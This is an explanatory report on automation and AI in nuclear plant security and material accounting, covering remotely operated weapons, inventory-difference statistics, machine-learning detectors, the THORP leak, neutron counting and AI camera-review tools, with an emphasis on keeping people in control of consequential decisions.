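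In May 2026 The Nuclear Company launched a security platform that includes autonomous drones and robots, according to World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform*. The launch isn't evidence that any plant has let the robots patrol alone. Outside the nuclear industry, New York tried a security robot in its subway and ended the pilot in 2024.

### Remotely operated weapons

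Guard forces are expensive, which is much of the reason for these trials. Physical security accounts for about a tenth of US nuclear plants' operating and maintenance costs, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary had more than 1,800 officers and staff across 13 sites in March 2026, the UK Defence Journal reported. The Winfrith specification lists armed police among the measures a new system might reduce or replace, though the system would be unarmed.

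A remotely operated weapon is a gun on a motorised mount with a camera. An officer in a protected room watches the video, aims and fires, so a person still decides on every shot. An autonomous weapon would select and engage a target without further human action. A 2023 US Defense Department directive, which covers the military but not power companies, uses essentially the same definition and calls for designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

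Software can blur the distinction between human and automated decisions to fire. Suppose it finds a person, labels them an attacker, aims, and gives the officer two seconds to approve the shot. The officer formally makes the decision but has almost no basis for refusing. To make a real decision, the officer needs enough time and a good enough picture to identify the target without relying on the software's label.

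Remotely operated weapons have been part of US nuclear security for years, at least at nuclear weapons facilities. American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant* reported that guards at Y-12 would use a joystick to control machine guns from up to a mile away. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Security Technologies* includes a plan to help deploy remotely operated weapons at one or more civil plants. A target that low suggests that they were rare or absent at US power reactors when the laboratory set it.

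US policy does not rule out these weapons. Mondaq's *NRC Proposed Weapons Rule On Preemption Authority And Enhanced Weapons* describes an earlier proposal to let plants, with the commission's approval, hold remotely operated weapons that state or local law might otherwise restrict. The commission issued its final weapons rule in March 2023. The current text on the eCFR website lets plants with this kind of approval assign the relevant duties only to security personnel who have passed a firearms background check, which implies a human user.

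The 2026 reactor proposal also assumes that people will carry out any use of force. It would require plants to have "properly trained, qualified and equipped personnel" to interdict and neutralise attackers. Another clause lets a plant meet its response requirements through "alternative means" if it describes them in its security plan and keeps a technical basis on file. The commission explains this clause as a way to use police or other offsite responders, so it almost certainly didn't have autonomous guns in mind, but the wording doesn't rule them out. The commission could fix this by adding a sentence that requires a person to authorise each use of lethal force.

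The law also limits what guards may shoot at. US plant security forces have no authority to intercept or shoot down drones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security*, as it stood in April 2025. Plants must report drone sightings instead. A plant therefore couldn't use a remotely operated gun on a drone, even with better tracking software.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

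The harder a mistake is to undo, the earlier a person needs to be involved. An audit afterwards is enough for an action that the plant can correct the next day, and supervision is enough for one that a person can stop in time. Staff can reopen a gate that locked by mistake, but they cannot undo a shot, so a person needs to approve firing beforehand.

Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on the circumstances. A gate that refuses an office worker on an ordinary morning causes a short delay. If it refused a reactor operator during an emergency, it could contribute to an accident, and reopening it ten minutes later might be too late. The proposed US rule would therefore require access systems to allow rapid entry and exit in emergencies. A plant might lower the gate's threshold for admitting people at such times and post an officer to watch who comes through.

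Waiting for human approval to shoot could also cause irreversible harm if attackers are about to destroy equipment that prevents a radioactive release. An autonomous weapon might react faster than an officer, and would keep working if the attackers cut its communications link. This is the best argument for such weapons, but a plant can solve much of the problem without them. Stronger barriers give the officer more time, and a second communications link makes the weapon harder to cut off.

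An autonomous weapon would also need an extremely low error rate. Suppose it uses cameras to classify 2,000 people a day and mistakenly classifies one in a million as an attacker. Over a year, it would make 730,000 classifications and have a roughly 52% chance of firing on at least one innocent person. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was that low, engineers would need about three million representative trials without a mistake.

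The plant could reduce the number of judgements by switching the weapon on only during a confirmed attack, but the people in view would then include guards, arriving police and fleeing staff. Many would be running and some would be armed, which would make them much harder for the software to distinguish from attackers than people walking to work are.

Correctly identifying an intruder doesn't settle whether to shoot. The Y-12 activists were intruders, but they surrendered to the first officer who drove to the scene. A weapon programmed to fire on anyone past the last fence could have killed them without misidentifying them. An officer with a remotely operated weapon and a loudspeaker could order them to stop and see whether they complied.

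## Accounting for nuclear material

Guards, gates and alarms can stop a theft while it is happening. If they miss it, or if the thief is an employee authorized to be in the vault, material accounting and control may be the only way to discover it. Staff can count sealed items such as fuel assemblies, but they have to measure powders and liquids. Every measurement has some error, so they must then decide whether a discrepancy in the figures is large enough to investigate.

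### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the plant calculates its inventory difference, which many technical papers call "material unaccounted for":

Inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Say the fuel plant starts the month with 100.0 kg of uranium, receives 50.0 kg and ships 48.0 kg. It should have 102.0 kg left, but staff measure 101.6 kg:

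100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0 − 101.6 = 0.4 kg

The 0.4 kg may be missing, or it may be measurement error. If the standard error of the inventory difference is 0.25 kg, a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm above 1.645 × 0.25, or 0.41 kg, so this month's difference is just too small to raise one.

Passing the test is weak evidence that nothing is missing. If someone had taken 0.4 kg, the test would have raised an alarm only 48% of the time. A thief would have to take 0.82 kg in one month for the chance of an alarm to reach 95%.

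The manager could lower the threshold to 0.25 kg, which would raise the chance of catching a 0.4 kg theft to 73%. But false alarms from the monthly test would rise from about one every 20 months to about one every six months. Halving the measurement error would work much better, because the test would then catch the same theft 94% of the time at the original 5% false alarm rate.

Accounting is harder at large plants, because errors tend to grow with the amount of material. At a reprocessing plant that handles 10,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 0.1% error is 10 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a nuclear explosive.

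### Small losses over many months

An insider might take 0.1 kg a month. Each monthly test would have an 11% chance of raising an alarm, not much more than the 5% chance when nothing is missing. After a year, the insider would have taken 1.2 kg.

The obvious remedy is to add up the twelve monthly inventory differences, but the analyst has to calculate the error of the total correctly. The closing inventory for January is also the opening inventory for February. If staff measure it 0.2 kg too low, January's difference comes out 0.2 kg too high and February's 0.2 kg too low. Errors in neighbouring months therefore partly cancel, and in the yearly total every inventory except the first and last cancels out.

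The 0.25 kg standard error could come from an error of about 0.17 kg in each inventory and 0.05 kg in the month's receipts and shipments. If the errors in receipts and shipments are independent from month to month, the standard error for the year is:

√(0.03 + 0.03 + 12 × 0.0025) = 0.30 kg

The alarm threshold for the year is then 0.49 kg, and the test would detect the 1.2 kg theft 99% of the time. An analyst who wrongly treated the monthly differences as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.87 kg and set the threshold at 1.42 kg. With that threshold, the test would detect the theft only 23% of the time.

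A systematic error is the same in every measurement, so it accumulates instead of canceling out, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. If a badly calibrated scale makes the same 0.05 kg error in the transfers every month, the errors add up to 0.6 kg over the year, and the chance of catching the theft falls to 58% even with the correct threshold.

Waiting a year also gives the thief plenty of time to get away. Plants can instead use a sequential test, which updates after every balance. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, describe the standard method. For each period, software works out the inventory difference to expect from the earlier ones, subtracts it from the actual figure and scales the result by its standard error. This removes the correlation between periods. Page's test, which dates from 1954, then keeps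 a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here x is the scaled result for the period and k is a small allowance for chance. With k at 0.5, four results of 1.0 in a row take the total to 2.0, although none would pass the 1.645 threshold by itself. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good months doesn't hide a later theft. A joint version runs two totals side by side, one suited to sudden losses and the other to slow ones. Burr and Hamada (2014) apply one to accounting data.

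### What software does already, and what AI adds

Most of this work is easy to automate with fixed rules. A scale can send its reading straight to the database, and software can update the inventory after each transfer, match shipments with receipts and run the tests. An auditor with a calculator can check the results. A person still has to choose the error estimates and the threshold, and the mistake in the yearly test above came from those choices.

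AI methods look for patterns that nobody has specified. Baweja and colleagues list three uses: describing how material normally moves, flagging unusual transactions and generating synthetic data. *Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, a conference paper published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also explores ways to analyze transaction data.

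At the fuel plant, each transaction record lists the time, weight, type of material, origin, destination and names of the people involved. A clustering algorithm groups similar transactions. One group might be 5 kg batches that go from the vault to the presses on weekday mornings, and another might be scrap that comes back on Fridays. An anomaly detector would then flag a 0.3 kg transfer on a Sunday night because it is far from every group.

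Such a detector complements the material balance but can't replace it. The Sunday transfer may be legitimate, and it wouldn't affect the inventory difference if staff recorded it correctly. A thief who skims a little from each weekday batch creates no unusual transaction, so only the measurements can show the loss.

The detector also creates work. If the plant records 20,000 transactions a year and the software flags 1% of them, there are 200 to investigate, or about four a week. At three hours each, that takes 600 hours a year, and staff will probably find no thefts.

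Synthetic data help make up for the shortage of real thefts to learn from. Baweja and colleagues report that the IAEA uses machine learning to create artificial accounting and verification data, which outside researchers can use without seeing confidential records. The data are also useful for training staff, but less useful as proof that a detector works, because a simulated theft follows a pattern that its developers or their software created.

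### Machine learning against the standard test

Researchers at Sandia compared machine learning with Page's test on a simulated reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Their work was for IAEA safeguards, which are meant to detect diversion by a state, but the same statistics apply to theft by an insider.

*Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2020) simulates a thief who removes 8 kg of plutonium and replaces it with something else. A neural network trained only on normal operation predicts the output of each process step from the previous 200 hours of input. Software compares the prediction with the measurement and labels each hour normal or abnormal. It raises an alarm only when abnormal hours come close together, because measurement error produces a few abnormal hours even when nothing is wrong.

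| Time taken to remove 8 kg | Standard test | Machine learning | Standard test, matched sensors | Machine learning, matched sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance period | 62% | 7% | 74% | 100% |
| One and a half periods | 22% | 4% | 45% | 100% |
| Two periods | 23% | 5% | 33% | 99% |

"Matched" means the researchers gave every sensor the same systematic error. Without this, machine learning was close to useless. If its false alarm rate was 5%, the rate Shoman and colleagues used a year later, it raised an alarm during thefts about as often as it would have with nothing missing.

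Matching the sensors helps the network more than it helps Page's test, because the network compares sensors with each other, while Page's test depends on the total error. If the input sensor reads 1% high and the output sensor 2% low, there is a permanent gap between the network's prediction and the measurement, and a theft has to be distinguished from that gap.

An earlier version of the study, *Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2019), reported better results for machine learning. Even with unmatched sensors, machine learning caught 80% of thefts that took half a balance period, against 65% for the standard test. It did worse on all the slower thefts of the same amount. The two methods can't be compared directly, though, because machine learning covered only a small part of the area that the standard test covered,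 and the sensors had different errors.

The near-perfect results with matched sensors are probably too good for a real plant. The simulation made the systematic errors exactly equal, while a plant could only bring them close together and would have to keep them there. It would also need the other conditions that Shoman and colleagues assumed in 2021:

- **Training data.** The researchers used 100 simulated years of operation. Britain's THORP reprocessing plant ran for 24 years in total.
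- **A stable process.** After a simulated upset such as a small leak, the network's predictions stayed poor even when the upset was over. It needed retraining on the new conditions.
- **A well-chosen alarm rule.** Several rules gave the same 5% false alarm rate, but the choice among them changed the detection of the most abrupt theft by 23%.

Retraining creates a security problem as well as a technical one. If someone is already stealing material when the plant collects the new data, the network will learn to treat the theft as normal. The plant should therefore measure its inventory before it accepts a retrained model.

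A plant also cannot get enough data simply by pooling records from many years. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that each measurement campaign has its own calibration errors, so the pooled data vary more than data from any single campaign. In their illustration, the standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.4. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect a loss of 3.0 on that scale only 69% of the time, down from 91%. They conclude that this type of machine learning is guaranteed to do worse than standard methods unless the plant deals with systematic error separately.

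The alternative is to train a model on labelled examples of theft. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, tried this on a simulated uranium enrichment plant with three patterns of loss. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of losses caught. A model trained on the easiest pattern learned to recognise only that pattern, scoring 0.99 on it, 0.02 on the next and 0.00 on the hardest.

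Training on randomised, deliberately unrealistic losses helped. The most consistent of these models scored between 0.41 and 0.60 on the three patterns, none of which were in its training data. Those scores are much better than zero but too low to justify replacing an accountant. Shoman (2024), in the overview *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, still called the approach preliminary. Shoman also wrote that machine learning worked well for monitoring fuel pebbles in one reactor design but "might not be necessary", because the expected anomalies were easy to detect anyway.

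These experiments are several years old, and a newer model might need less training data, but it would still have to work with the same measurements. For now, a plant could reasonably run machine learning alongside the standard tests as an extra source of alerts, but there is no good case for dropping the tests.

### Resolving a discrepancy

An alert says only that some figures don't fit. Someone then has to find out why, and this is much harder to automate.

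If the fuel plant's inventory difference were 0.6 kg, staff would stop moving the affected material and check the arithmetic. They would reweigh containers, starting with those that had moved recently, look for material left in equipment, and interview the people who had handled the material. Finally, someone who wasn't involved in the transfers would sign an explanation, with the new measurements attached, or report that the material was still missing.

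Software can help with much of this, for example by pointing out that a container recorded at 1.85 kg usually weighs about 1.25 kg, which would account for the whole 0.6 kg gap. But a month with hundreds of transactions will often include some entry that could explain the gap, and a language model can write a convincing paragraph about any of them. The explanation is only a guess until somebody weighs the container, and if the software closes the case itself, a coincidence in the records can hide a theft.

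Baweja and colleagues recommend that plants decide in advance who investigates an alert, what steps the investigators take and how long they have. They also recommend that the software show which patterns triggered the alert, and that plants keep using their traditional accounting methods alongside it. Events at THORP suggest that the deadline for investigating may matter most.

### The THORP leak

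THORP, at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. In 2004 a pipe leading to one of its measuring tanks began to crack. Nobody looked until April 2005, by which time 83 cubic metres of liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and, according to Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, 160 kg of plutonium, which is twenty times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg. The cell's steel lining held all of the liquid and nobody was hurt.

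This was an accident, not a theft, but the accounts couldn't have told the two apart. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that staff compared the uranium and plutonium expected from reactor records with the amounts measured in the tanks. The normal margin was plus or minus 0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International gives the sequence from the company's board of inquiry:

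| Date | What the accounts showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | A difference of 0.59% | Nobody treated it as significant |
| 17 March 2005 | 3%, confirmed by an independent check | Staff suspected a calculation error and work continued |
| 22 March | The August batch still looked unusual | A meeting put the problem down to calculation and work continued |
| 13 and 14 April | 3.9% and 9% | Managers learned of the problem and asked for a camera inspection |
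| 20 April | | The inspection found the liquid |

Sellafield staff confirmed a 3% difference, more than six times the normal margin, but didn't look inside the cell until 34 days later. Staff at every level believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error and that a new plant with welded pipes wouldn't leak, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

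Better automation would have helped at some points. In August 2004 a laboratory found 50 grams of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's drainage sump, where there should have been almost none. The computer link to the plant was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it until the leak was discovered. A working link could have exposed the leak more than seven months earlier. Simple software could also have compared the volumes sent to the measuring tank with those received. Burrows and colleagues say the plant's records showed a growing gap between the two, although it became noticeable only late in the leak.

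More alerts might not have been enough, though. Two later samples also contained uranium, and operators missed them among the other information they had to handle. The sump's level gauge had set off an alarm more than 100 times in eight months, mostly for low readings that staff had learned to ignore. The accounts took over a month to produce after each batch, and Livens and Bodel note that they were not meant for monitoring the plant.

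THORP lacked a rule that a large enough difference required someone to look at the material, whatever the likely explanation. Software could apply such a rule by blocking further transfers until a named person had signed off a physical check. False alarms would be expensive, since the shutdown after the leak reportedly cost £1 million a day in lost revenue. But a threshold of 3% would have been well above the normal margin, and a camera inspection takes far less time than the 20 months THORP spent closed.

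### When the records are wrong

All these tests assume that no one has falsified the records. If the fuel plant's thief had taken another 0.5 kg, the inventory difference would have been 0.9 kg, well above the threshold. Changing the recorded shipments from 48.0 to 48.5 kg would bring it back to 0.4 kg. A machine-learning model that reads the altered database has the same problem as the standard test, however powerful the model is.

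The customer's scale would still show 48.0 kg, which is why the plant needs records that no single employee can change. These might include the receiver's measurements, printed weighing slips, and a log that records every edit and that accounting staff can't alter. An anomaly detector could flag a shipment record that somebody edited two weeks after the shipment left. Baweja and colleagues recommend that people regularly review such logs.

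Records can also be wrong when nothing has been stolen. Russia's Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow, had used a computerised accounting system built on Microsoft software since 1996, according to Singh, Weil and colleagues. Around 2000, its scientists found that Microsoft database software donated by Los Alamos National Laboratory was losing track of files on nuclear material. The data were still in the database, but the accountants could not see the files, according to *Nukes* (Blair, 2001), an opinion article by the president of the Center for Defense Information. Blair wrote that the Russians warned the United States, which used the same software, and that a newer version had a milder form of the bug and a security hole.

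*How Bill put us all at nuclear risk* (Hirst, 2001) reports that Microsoft confirmed the bug had caused data loss and said the company had fixed it. Microsoft and the US authorities disputed Blair's claim that the bug was a real threat to security. There is no evidence that anyone stole material because of it.

The bug could still have been dangerous because it could have masked a real loss in the material balance. If the record of a 2 kg container disappears, the plant measures 2 kg more than its records show, and the inventory difference is −2 kg. A one-sided test for losses ignores this apparent gain. If the container itself then disappears, the difference returns to zero. Plants should therefore investigate unexplained gains as well as losses.

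Blair reported that the Russians had kept their old paper records and could compare them with the database, while the Americans had thrown theirs away. A separate electronic copy would serve the same purpose as paper, provided that it runs on different software and has different administrators.

Two-person control protects both the material and its records when material is moved. Two authorised people who both understand the task keep each other and the material in sight, and both sign for what they moved. Corrections to the records can also require two people, with one proposing the change and the other checking the container before approving it.

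The benefit of requiring two people is easy to estimate roughly. If each of 100 employees had a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one of them was. The chance that any particular pair were both willing would be one in a million, and the chance of finding at least one such pair among the 4,950 possible pairs would be about 0.5%. The true figure for pairs is higher, because thieves can recruit or threaten colleagues, and tired colleagues may sign without looking.

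Software can enforce the two-person rule by refusing a transfer unless two people have signed and both have badged into the vault. The access system would only need to return a yes or no on whether both had badged in, so the plant could keep its accounting and physical protection data separate. This is a better use of software than letting AI provide the second signature, which a plant short of staff may be tempted to do. An AI signature would leave one person alone with the material, and whoever administers the software could approve transfers without being in the room.

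## Measuring material and reviewing camera records

Staff have to measure the uranium in a container to find out how much there is. Tamper-proof logs and second signatures only make nuclear material records harder to falsify.

### What counts as direct evidence

A scale gives the weight of whatever is in the container, which may not all be uranium. Chemical analysis of a sample shows how much uranium each gram contains, but the laboratory uses up the sample and has to assume that the rest of the container is like it. Technicians can also measure the radiation that comes out of a closed container. The energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are inside, although dense material absorbs many of the rays before they escape. Neutrons escape more easily and are often a better guide to quantity. Plutonium also gives off heat as it decays, which a calorimeter can measure. *Nondestructive Assay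 of Nuclear Materials for Safeguards and Security* (Geist, Santi and Swinhoe, eds., 2024) is the standard reference on gamma, neutron and heat measurements.

The basic principles are the same whether the measurements serve nuclear security or safeguards, according to *Nuclear Material Accounting and Control Measurements* (2024).

Seals and camera records are also direct evidence, but of what has happened to a container rather than how much material it holds. An intact seal suggests that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement, so staff can keep relying on that measurement, though any error in it remains. Some of the checking is easy to automate. Shoman describes Inspecta, a prototype digital assistant that uses text and speech recognition to help inspectors verify seals. An inspector can confirm a seal number at a glance, but needs more judgement to decide whether a scratch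 on the seal means tampering.

### From neutron counts to a mass

Aucott, Geist and colleagues (2021), in *HENC Modeling Measurement Uncertainties*, estimated how accurately a neutron counter could measure six tonnes of plutonium that the US Savannah River Site was preparing to ship to an underground repository. The plutonium belonged to the US government, but IAEA inspectors use the same kind of measurement at civil plants.

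Some plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. The counter surrounds the container and records pairs of neutrons that arrive almost together, which helps distinguish them from neutrons from other sources.

A rate of pairs isn't a mass, so the counter needs calibration. Technicians first measure five standards whose plutonium content they know from calorimetry, and software fits a curve through the results. The curve converts the rate for a new container into an "effective" mass of plutonium-240. Two other isotopes also produce neutron pairs, at different rates per gram, so the effective mass is a weighted sum:

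m(eff) = 2.54 m₂₃₈ + m₂₄₀ + 1.68 m₂₄₂

To get from there to the total mass of plutonium, technicians need the fraction R of each isotope, which they take from a gamma measurement or from earlier records:

M = m(eff) ÷ (2.54 R₂₃₈ + R₂₄₀ + 1.68 R₂₄₂)

Suppose the curve gives an effective mass of 12 g, and the plutonium is 6% plutonium-240 with negligible amounts of the other two isotopes. The container then holds 12 ÷ 0.06, or 200 g, of plutonium.

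The result also needs an uncertainty. For pure weapons-grade material, Aucott and colleagues put the errors at 1.2% for calibration, 1.0% for random variation in the count, 3.4% for packaging, mixing and position, 1.0% for impurities and 2.0% for the isotope fractions. If these errors are independent, the total is:

√(1.2² + 1.0² + 3.4² + 1.0² + 2.0²) = 4.4%

The stated mass is therefore 200 g, with a standard error of about 9 g. Part of that error comes from the plywood inside the container, which affects the neutrons and can be damper in some seasons. Counting for longer wouldn't reduce that part. ASTM's *C1207-10(2018)* (2018), a technical standard for this type of measurement, links precision to counting time but bias to the size, density and composition of the item.

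Impurities can make the measurement far less certain. Beryllium and fluorine, for example, produce extra neutrons when alpha particles from the plutonium hit them. For very impure material with a lot of beryllium, the total uncertainty rises to 59%, so the same 200 g would have a standard error of nearly 120 g. The repository accepts a container only if the measured fissile content plus twice its uncertainty is below 380 g. By that rule, a container could hold about 349 g of the pure material but only 174 g of the impure. These error estimates come from computer simulations, and some use the worst case, so the real errors may be smaller.

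### What software decides and what people choose

Software has done most of the calculation for decades. *IAEA Neutron Coincidence Counting (INCC) and DEMING Least Squares Fitting* (1998) describes two programs that inspectors use to calibrate counters and verify material. The division of work usually looks something like this:

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Counts pairs, corrects for background and drops readings that fail statistical tests | Chooses how long to count |
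| Calibration | Fits the curve | Chooses the standards and decides which category the item belongs to |
| Isotope fractions | Analyses the gamma spectrum | Decides whether to use a new spectrum or earlier records |
| Result | Calculates the mass and its uncertainty | Accepts the result, repeats the measurement or rejects it |

The choice of category can affect the result more than the software's calculations do. In the simulations, the pure-material curve overstated the plutonium in some high-beryllium items by 205%. If a technician put one of those items in the pure category, the software would report about three times the true mass, with an uncertainty of only 4.4%.

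The ASTM standard assumes that the calibration materials match the items. *How to Calibrate a Neutron Correlation Counter* also recommends representative items of known content, but notes that a plant can't always get them. Averaging over five calibration standards reduces the effect of their individual errors, but if staff measure all five in the same damp week, the measurements will all share the same error from the plywood.

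The printed uncertainty also needs checking. In *Total Measurement Uncertainty in Neutron Coincidence Multiplicity Analysis*, McElroy (2020) works through an example in which the method used by most current software understates the uncertainty. A plant that accepted every result with a small printed uncertainty would accept some wrong results.

A plant could safely automate some rejections, for instance when a container's neutron measurement disagrees with its weight, because a wrong rejection adds only an hour of counting. A person should still approve any unusual result before it enters the accounts, because a wrong acceptance can go unnoticed for months.

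### When a model replaces the measurement

A neutron counter can measure plutonium automatically with nobody in the room. It detects neutrons from the plutonium, so the count falls if some of the material goes missing. A model can instead infer how much material is in a tank from flow, temperature and pressure readings elsewhere in the plant. If the tank leaks and none of those sensors responds, the inferred amount stays the same.

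Large plants need many expensive laboratory analyses. Shoman suggests that machine learning could reduce the number by making more use of data that plants already collect. It might also help with molten salt reactors, whose liquid fuel is hard to account for by traditional methods. But Shoman warns that a model built around one reactor design may not work for another.

Scott Purvis, the IAEA official who told Hewes that models were hard to trust, was most concerned about this kind of replacement. He said that when a model replaces direct measurements and staff's experience with a particular facility, it becomes "impractical to place any assurance in the system's integrity" unless people already have a comprehensive understanding of how and why the algorithm makes its decisions.

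Simple arithmetic confirms part of this warning. Suppose 49 kg of uranium in solution flows into a tank, but a faulty meter reads 50 kg. The plant's records and a model that relies on the meter both give 50 kg, so the inventory difference is zero and nobody investigates. If staff measured the volume and analysed a sample, they would find 49 kg. The model's agreement with the records is not evidence that they are correct, because both rely on the same faulty reading.

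The result is different if the model doesn't use the meter. It could predict the flow from pump speed and tank levels, and software could compare the prediction with the meter's reading. If the standard errors are 1% for the meter and 2% for the model, and they are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is:

√(1² + 2²) = 2.2%

A gap of more than 4.4% would then occur by chance only about one time in 20. This check would probably expose a jammed meter or one whose signal someone had replaced with false data. In the same article, Hewes mentions using AI in this way to warn operators about a cyberattack. But the check would catch the 2% error in the example only about 15% of the time, and it would be much less useful if the attacker could also alter the model's inputs.

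Purvis's warning therefore holds for a model that replaces a measurement, but it is too broad for one that checks a measurement. The condition about understanding would also rule out almost all large neural networks, however well they performed in tests, because nobody understands them comprehensively.

Plants test neutron counters against known standards, but technicians also know from physics which changes, such as impurities or moisture, could upset the reading, so they know when to recalibrate. They have no such list for a trained network. Brown (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science, and Technology*, similarly warns that AI in security systems may have vulnerabilities that neither the operator nor the system immediately detects. A sensible compromise would be to use inferred values for hourly estimates and keep direct measurement for the inventory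 that closes each accounting period.

### Errors outside the training conditions

Researchers proposed software to find the peaks in a gamma spectrum as early as 1967. Neural networks can learn from the whole spectrum, but they need many labelled examples. Real ones are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use simulated spectra.

Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, tested a network trained on simulated spectra on spectra from a real detector. It identified the isotopes correctly in 75% of the real test spectra. The researchers then used unlabeled real spectra to train the network to make its internal representations of simulated and real spectra more alike, while still classifying the simulated ones correctly. This raised its accuracy on the real test spectra to 90%.

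Errors fell from about 25 in 100 to 10, which is a large improvement, but the network would still be a poor basis for accounting. At the same rate, it would misidentify about 48 containers in a store of 500. It also identifies only isotopes, so staff would need another method to find the mass. They could reasonably use the network to flag containers whose spectrum doesn't match the label, then have a technician measure those again.

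Lalor and colleagues distinguish several ways real conditions can differ from the training data. A plant may have more heavily shielded items than the simulation did, or a different mix of isotopes. The hardest change to correct is when the same isotope produces a different spectrum, perhaps because the detector has drifted or the background has changed, both ordinary events at a working plant. The adaptation also needs spectra from the new setting in advance, so it offers little assurance about an item unlike anything the plant has held before.

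Inferred measurements have a similar weakness, as the small leak in Sandia's simulated reprocessing plant showed.

### The European Commission's camera-review tool

Reviewing recorded video is a more promising use for AI, because most of the footage shows nothing of interest and reviewers have weeks or months to check it. The best-known recent example is a safeguards tool from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Inspectors use it to review recordings made between inspections, not to assess live alarms.

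Inspectors already had software to narrow the search. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) describes the usual method, which flags changes in areas of the image that an inspector has marked. This method works well for regular processes, but the inspector has to know the process to mark the right areas.

Inspectors teach the new tool what to look for. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A general vision network, already trained on other images, picks out the features of each picture, and a small classifier then sorts the pictures into relevant and irrelevant. Inspectors train the classifier by labeling a limited number of images. The software helps them choose which images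 to label and applies the labels to similar ones.

An earlier paper on the approach, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023), explains why the inspectors do this themselves. Facilities differ too much for one model to suit them all, and the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside labelling company.

*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (Joint Research Centre, 2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events for focused manual review by 98%, from 700 to 11 over six months. Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, are now introducing it at installations across the EU.

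The IAEA is working on similar software. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) trained networks to spot casks of spent fuel moving from cooling ponds to dry storage. The software flags each movement and can prefill a report template for an inspector to interpret. In *FATCAT*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues take a more flexible approach, using general-purpose models that let a reviewer search images by typing a description.

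All of these tools require someone to know roughly what to look for. Sandia developed an alternative that learns only from normal footage and flags whatever looks different, and has since passed it to the IAEA, according to Shoman. It could catch an event that nobody thought to label, but it would probably also flag harmless changes, such as a new forklift.

### What a 98% reduction leaves out

The Joint Research Centre says its tool still spots "everything that matters" and promises "complete reliability", but it doesn't give a rate of missed events or say how many of the 11 remaining events were relevant. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues report a validation campaign at the inspectorates, but their abstract doesn't give a miss rate either.

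The IAEA's published results don't settle the question for its own software. Thomas and colleagues found in 2024 that their networks were far more accurate than motion detection. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues reported that an earlier version had a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 images. That score combines how many casks the software finds with how many of its detections are correct, across a range of settings. It doesn't mean the software misses 7.1% of cask movements, because each movement may appear in many images and the software may need to recognise the cask in only a few.

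A reduction figure is even less informative about how many relevant events a tool misses. Suppose five of the 700 events are relevant. A tool that chose 11 events at random would also achieve a 98% reduction, but it would usually miss all five. It would still classify about 98% of the events correctly, because nearly all of them are irrelevant. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that AI used in drug safety can likewise appear accurate but lack practical value.

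Inspectors could check the tool by reviewing a sample of the 689 events it set aside. This can reveal a tool that is failing badly, but it can't rule out that the tool missed something important. If the tool had missed 20 events, inspectors who reviewed 100 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had missed only one, their chance of finding it would be about 15%.

A better test would use events that inspectors already know are relevant. To meet the same standard as the alarm filter, 98% with 95% confidence, the tool would have to catch 149 in a row. If a camera recorded 11 relevant events every six months, collecting that many would take about seven years. Pooling results from many cameras would show how well the method works on average, but each camera has its own model, and a good average wouldn't prove that each model was reliable. Inspectors could stage movements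 in front of a camera to get more events for testing its model.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of an expert workshop, concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The Joint Research Centre likewise says that inspectors keep full control over the outcome of the review. They decide what the 11 events mean, but they have no control over the other 689 unless they look at them.

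A fuel plant could use similar software to review recordings from its vault, with two extra precautions. First, a second person should check the labels on the training images, because the labels influence which events reviewers never see, and the person who applies them could be an insider. Second, the plant should keep all the footage. If the inventory difference later passed its alarm threshold, staff could review every event from that period, including those the software had set aside.

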